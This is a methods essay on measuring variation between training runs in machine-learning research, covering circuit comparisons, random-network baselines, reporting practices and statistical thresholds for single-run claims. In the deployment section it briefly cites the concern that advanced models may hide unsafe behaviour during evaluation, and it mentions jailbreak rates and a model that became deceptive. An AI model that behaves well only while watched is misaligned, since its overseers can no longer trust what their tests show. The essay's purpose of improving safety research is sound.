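To tell whether two training runs produced different circuits, a researcher first has to measure how much repeated circuit searches vary on a fixed model. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one pretrained model twice, searches each copy for a circuit, and finds that the two circuits overlap by 0.55. If two searches of the same copy also overlap by 0.55, there is no evidence that the runs differ. If repeated searches of one copy overlap by 0.95, the runs probably do have different circuits.

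With five runs and three searches per run, each on separate prompts, there are 15 pairs of circuits from the same run and 90 from different runs. The difference in average overlap between these two groups shows how much variation retraining adds to the noise from the search. As with other pairwise comparisons, an interval for the recipe should come from resampling the five runs, not the 105 pairs. If searches of the same model barely agree, a small difference is inconclusive, because noise could hide a real one. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most searches, which would reduce the noise before any comparison between runs.

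This calculation works directly only when the copies share a pretrained model, because corresponding heads then have the same number in each copy. For separately pretrained models, the researcher has to match the components first or compare something else, such as how much performance falls when the heads with a given attention pattern are disabled. In either case, a structural difference matters for a claim about function only if it changes what the circuit does.

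### Testing against random networks

Interpretability methods can also find explanations in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it pictures of people and found apparent responses to their emotions. The cause was a failure to correct for testing many parts of the brain. The paper proposes applying the same interpretability method to a trained network and to copies with randomised weights. If B random networks are tested, the p-value is

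p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The test needs no training, so it takes little compute even for large models.

Comparing a trained network with randomised copies can overturn results that look strong. One paper trained probes to detect positive and negative film reviews from the activations of BERT. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, probes beat the randomised copies only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since a lot of it is already in the input and survives a pass through random layers. A third experiment used probes to predict the location of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes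 on the input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the random networks.

The test doesn't replace retraining, because it uses only one trained BERT. The 100 randomised copies show precisely what an untrained network would score, but not how much trained networks vary. A circuit that forms in one seed out of 50 could pass with the smallest possible p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists variance across seeds as a form of estimation error, separate from the problems that random networks reveal.

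Retraining doesn't replace the test either. A probe that can read sentiment from a random network will probably also succeed on every retrained BERT, so a hundred seeds would only make the false conclusion seem better supported. To check the claim that nearly every run learns a mechanism, a researcher can apply the test to each trained model and count how many pass.

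## What studies report, and what to do when retraining is too expensive

Few published models come with information about how a second training run might have differed. When researchers can't afford one, they can repeat part of the training, study smaller or public models, or check whether a difference is too large for run-to-run noise to explain. Each substitute misses some of the variation that full retraining would show.

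### Model cards and papers

Choi and colleagues examined the model cards (public descriptions) of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They took the 100 most downloaded and drew 200 at random from the rest of the top 5,000. Of the 198 random models that had a card, 65% listed their training settings and 56% listed a fixed seed, usually 42, which a popular training library fills in by default. Only three of these cards reported results from more than one training run, and none of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models did. No card in either group reported how often runs fail. Two cards described the published model as the best of three seeds but gave no results for the other two.

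Bethard surveyed 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned both neural networks and random seeds. Of these, 24 used a single fixed seed, and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed. Bethard calls both practices risky, but varying only the seed is the right design for a claim about a training recipe, so the relevant figure here is the 28% that used a single seed. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that never mention seeds, and those probably used just one.

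*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some detail. This is weak evidence because one person coded only ten papers, and the 95% interval for the share with outside verification reaches 28%. Outside verification also doesn't require retraining, since another team can retest the same weights. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of one new class of models, found that 12 of 27 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results.

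Reporting rules don't fully solve this. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that authors fill in conference checklists themselves, so a completed checklist doesn't prove that the error bars come from real runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a measure of uncertainty and gives full credit only if the developer states the number of evaluation runs per model. A developer could meet that standard by evaluating one trained model ten times.

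Publication can also favour lucky runs. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), the best and worst of 10,000 image-classifier seeds differed by about two percentage points, more than the improvement usually considered significant in the field. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of only about 0.26 points, so two randomly chosen runs would rarely differ by more than 0.7 points. The two-point gap matters if trial and error and peer review select the luckiest results, as the paper suggests they may.

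### How recent studies deal with the cost

Three recent studies show different compromises, though they are not a representative sample. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained seven language models to give safe, useful answers to sensitive questions instead of refusing. They did not have the resources to retrain every model with several seeds, so they took two of the trained models and sampled answers to 50 prompts five times. The share of answers judged more helpful than the original model's varied by only a few percentage points across the samples. They acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining.

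A partial repeat might have been feasible. Training and testing their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 20 GPU-hours, and they say smaller models need proportionally less. By that rule, nine more runs of the 8-billion-parameter model would take about as much compute as one more run of the largest. Those nine runs would have given a measured SD for one model and a rough guide to the SD for the other six.

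*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used three seeds on a single 0.8-billion-parameter model and limits its findings to that model. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained only once per setting because repeated pretraining is expensive, but checked whether the same trends appeared across model sizes and several other settings.

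It is worth checking how long retraining would take before settling for a substitute. Choi and colleagues needed under seven minutes to train and test BERT-base 59 times, and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B.

### Repeating part of the training

Researchers who can't repeat pretraining can often repeat post-training, but this misses the variation that comes from pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' small models, repeating post-training alone captures about 37% of the within-recipe variance in average jailbreak vulnerability, so the resulting SD would be about 0.6 (√0.37) times the full SD. This ratio would differ for other measures, and nobody knows what it is for frontier models.

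Researchers can also save a checkpoint late in a run, say at 90% of training, and finish the run several times with different data orders. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, repeated a late training stage in this way. Kwok and colleagues found that disturbances usually have less effect later in training, so these late branches will probably vary less than full runs. If the branches disagree, full runs probably would too, but agreement is only weak evidence about anything that formed before the split. Branches that split at 90% can't be used to test whether every run develops 1-back heads, for example, because those form after about a thousand steps.

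The opposite approach is to start several full-size runs and stop them early. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that partly trained large models are better than fully trained smaller models at predicting what the finished model memorises. This is a reason to consider short full-size runs, but those checkpoints came from the same run as the finished model, so the result doesn't show that early differences between seeds last until the end of training.

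### Smaller models and public suites

Complete runs at a smaller scale include every source of randomness, but they use a different training recipe. The SD may differ in the larger model, as it did between BERT-base and BERT-large, and some behaviours appear only in large models. Small runs are therefore better evidence that a result can vary than that it is stable in a larger model.

Using public suites of trained models avoids the cost of training. PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five model sizes, and DataDecide has three seeds for each of 25 pretraining datasets. Knopov and Shvai analysed the MultiBERTs and 1,000 image classifiers, all from such collections. They recomputed every classifier's answers, and the accuracies matched the published ones for all but one classifier, which differed by a single image. Rivière and Trott also used public seeds, and they repeated their full analysis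 on a model about 30 times larger.

The main limitation is that researchers can use a suite to study only the data and training methods its developers included, and the public language-model suites are mostly small models without safety training. Papers that use PolyPythias also share the same ten runs per size. If five of them agree, that may confirm that the analysis is sound, but the evidence for each size still comes from ten runs, not 50.

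### One run in each of several settings

Single runs in many settings can support a broad claim. If a new method beats the old one in all eight settings tested, with separate runs in each, a sign-flip test gives p = 0.008. This is good evidence that the method tends to help across such settings, but weak evidence that it helps in any particular one.

Exceptions are especially hard to interpret. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, Mistral 24B became less helpful after training, winning 38% of comparisons with the original model and losing 54%. They suggest that Mistral models are harder to steer, but an unlucky run could also explain the result. A separate run that used a larger model's answers as training data gave a similar result (40% wins, 55% losses), which makes bad luck less likely.

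Differences between model families combine the effects of their training recipes, chance variation between runs, and test noise. If results hardly differ across many families, the between-run variance is probably small too, but one run per family can't explain large differences. Families also share data and methods, and, as Trott notes, the available models don't represent all possible ones.

### Variation within one run

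Measurements from one run normally can't replace the between-run SD, but Verma accepts a single seed when those measurements suggest that the variation between runs must be small. Verma's example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by having a small model draft several tokens for a larger one to check. The number of accepted tokens varied little between prompts, and the result changed by only 1.6 percentage points across sampling settings, so Verma puts the uncertainty at about two points. That estimate is reasonable for the system tested, but it doesn't limit how much results could vary between training runs. Liao and Liang measured each of their three models precisely, yet the models behaved very differently from one another.

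Verma also had to retract a single-seed claim that training with a 4-bit number format gave the same quality as 16-bit training.

### When one run per recipe is enough

A single run can support a claim about one model or about what a recipe can produce. One run of each recipe can also support a comparison between recipes if the difference is large enough.

Suppose two recipes have the same average score and the same between-run SD, σ. The difference between one run of each then has an SD of √2 × σ. In 95% of such comparisons it falls within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, of zero. An observed difference D is outside this noise band only if

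σ < D/2.8

For a difference D of five points, σ must be below 1.8 points. When a researcher compares a trained model with the fixed model it started from, only the trained model's score varies, so the limit rises to about D/2. For ten planned comparisons, the usual correction for multiple tests lowers the first limit to about D/4.

The table applies the calculation to SDs from the retraining experiments described earlier.

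| Setting | SD between runs (points) | Difference needed with one run per recipe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 7B model, tests with over 1,000 items | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.5 |
| Stable fine-tuning, single task | 0.1 to 3.3 | 0.3 to 9 |
| Reinforcement learning, average over several benchmarks | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, single benchmark | 0.6 to 3.4 | 1.7 to 9 |
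| Average jailbreak compliance, 1B models | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Harmfulness after fine-tuning a 1B model (widest case) | about 4 | 11 |

These thresholds are for judging results, not for planning studies. A true difference of exactly 2.8σ would fall outside the band only about half the time, and 80% power requires a true difference of about 4σ.

A borrowed SD should come from the same kind of training, a similar test and a similar average score. To leave a safety margin, its upper 80% bound should be below the limit, which is 1.8 for a five-point difference. An SD of 1.0 from ten earlier runs is good enough, because its upper bound is 1.3. The same SD from three runs is not good enough, because its upper bound is 2.1.

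Even this margin can be too small. *Phantom Gains* reports three runs of the STaR method that raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, an SD of 0.75. On the same kind of problems, the first run of majority voting gained 4.0 points over the fixed starting model. That gain is distinguishable from run-to-run variation only if the SD is below 2.0. The SD borrowed from STaR meets that limit even when doubled to 1.5, but two further runs of majority voting lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 1.0 points. The calculation also assumes roughly normal scores, so it doesn't protect against occasional failed runs.

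If the budget allows a few extra runs, repeating the baseline gives a much more relevant SD. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) does this in an automated search for better control methods. It tries each new idea with one seed, then retrains only the best candidate with new seeds. It reports the average of the new runs, so the luck that helped the candidate win doesn't inflate the result. The candidate must beat the baseline by at least two SDs and meet the safety requirement in every new run.

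With five baseline runs and one run of a new recipe, the new score must differ from the baseline average by about 3.0 baseline SDs to be significant at the 5% level. With ten baseline runs, it must differ by 2.4 SDs. Both figures assume that scores vary as much under the new recipe as under the old one, which a single run can't show.

### Deploying one model and reusing a method

A developer about to deploy a frontier model can test that model directly, without retraining it. Choi and colleagues agree that a recipe's failure rate doesn't replace this check.

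However, a claim that the same safety training will work on the next model is about a recipe, or about a method used in several recipes. Results from earlier models provide some evidence for such a claim, but if a method has worked on five models in a row, and we treat these as independent trials, it could still fail up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. The next model may also differ from all five in ways that affect whether the method works.

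The failure rate matters less if developers can detect failures and retrain cheaply. A recipe that fails in one run in five needs only 1.25 runs on average to produce a model that passes. The extra quarter of a run costs little for a small classifier but a great deal for frontier pretraining.

Direct testing also has limits. Navaie notes that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. If the tests could miss this, the developer is relying partly on the training method, and one run is little evidence of how reliably that method works.

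Regulators may need to make the same distinction when companies retrain approved systems. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy users can expect. Choi and colleagues argue that the declared accuracy should describe the training recipe if the provider retrains the system, although the Act doesn't explicitly require a failure rate.

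### Wording for single-run findings

Some recent papers state precisely what their uncertainty estimates cover. *PaperCritic* (2026), which trains a model to review research papers, labels its results as single-run and says its intervals measure uncertainty from sampling test papers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses several training seeds and says its intervals cover variation across those seeds on a fixed set of problems, but not variation across new problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns against counting 200 test questions as 200 independent training seeds.

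A claim's verb or quantifier should also fit the interval. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked benchmark questions, repeated its key experiments with three more training seeds per model. It estimated the share of the leak's effect that its test missed. The interval's lower limit was 49.6%, just under half, so the paper describes the missed portion as "a substantial share" instead of "most".

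The examples below are invented:

| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| One model per dataset, 1,000 jailbreak prompts | "Our model trained on A complied with 12% of prompts, and our model trained on B with 7%. We trained each once." | "Training on A makes models easier to jailbreak." |
| One model became deceptive | "This recipe can produce a deceptive model." | "This recipe makes models deceptive." |
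| A circuit in one model | "This model uses the circuit to copy names." | "Language models use this circuit to copy names." |
| Five evaluations of one trained model | "We evaluated one trained model five times." | "Results are averages over five runs." |
| Similar scores from one run of each method | "We did not detect a difference, and one run each can't show equivalence." | "The methods work equally well." |

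A paper can also include the break-even figure. The first example could add: "This five-point difference is outside the 95% noise band only if the SD between runs is below 1.8 points. Chang and colleagues found an SD of about 3.4 points in small models." Readers would then know that the difference could easily be due to chance, and that measuring the SD between runs would settle the question.
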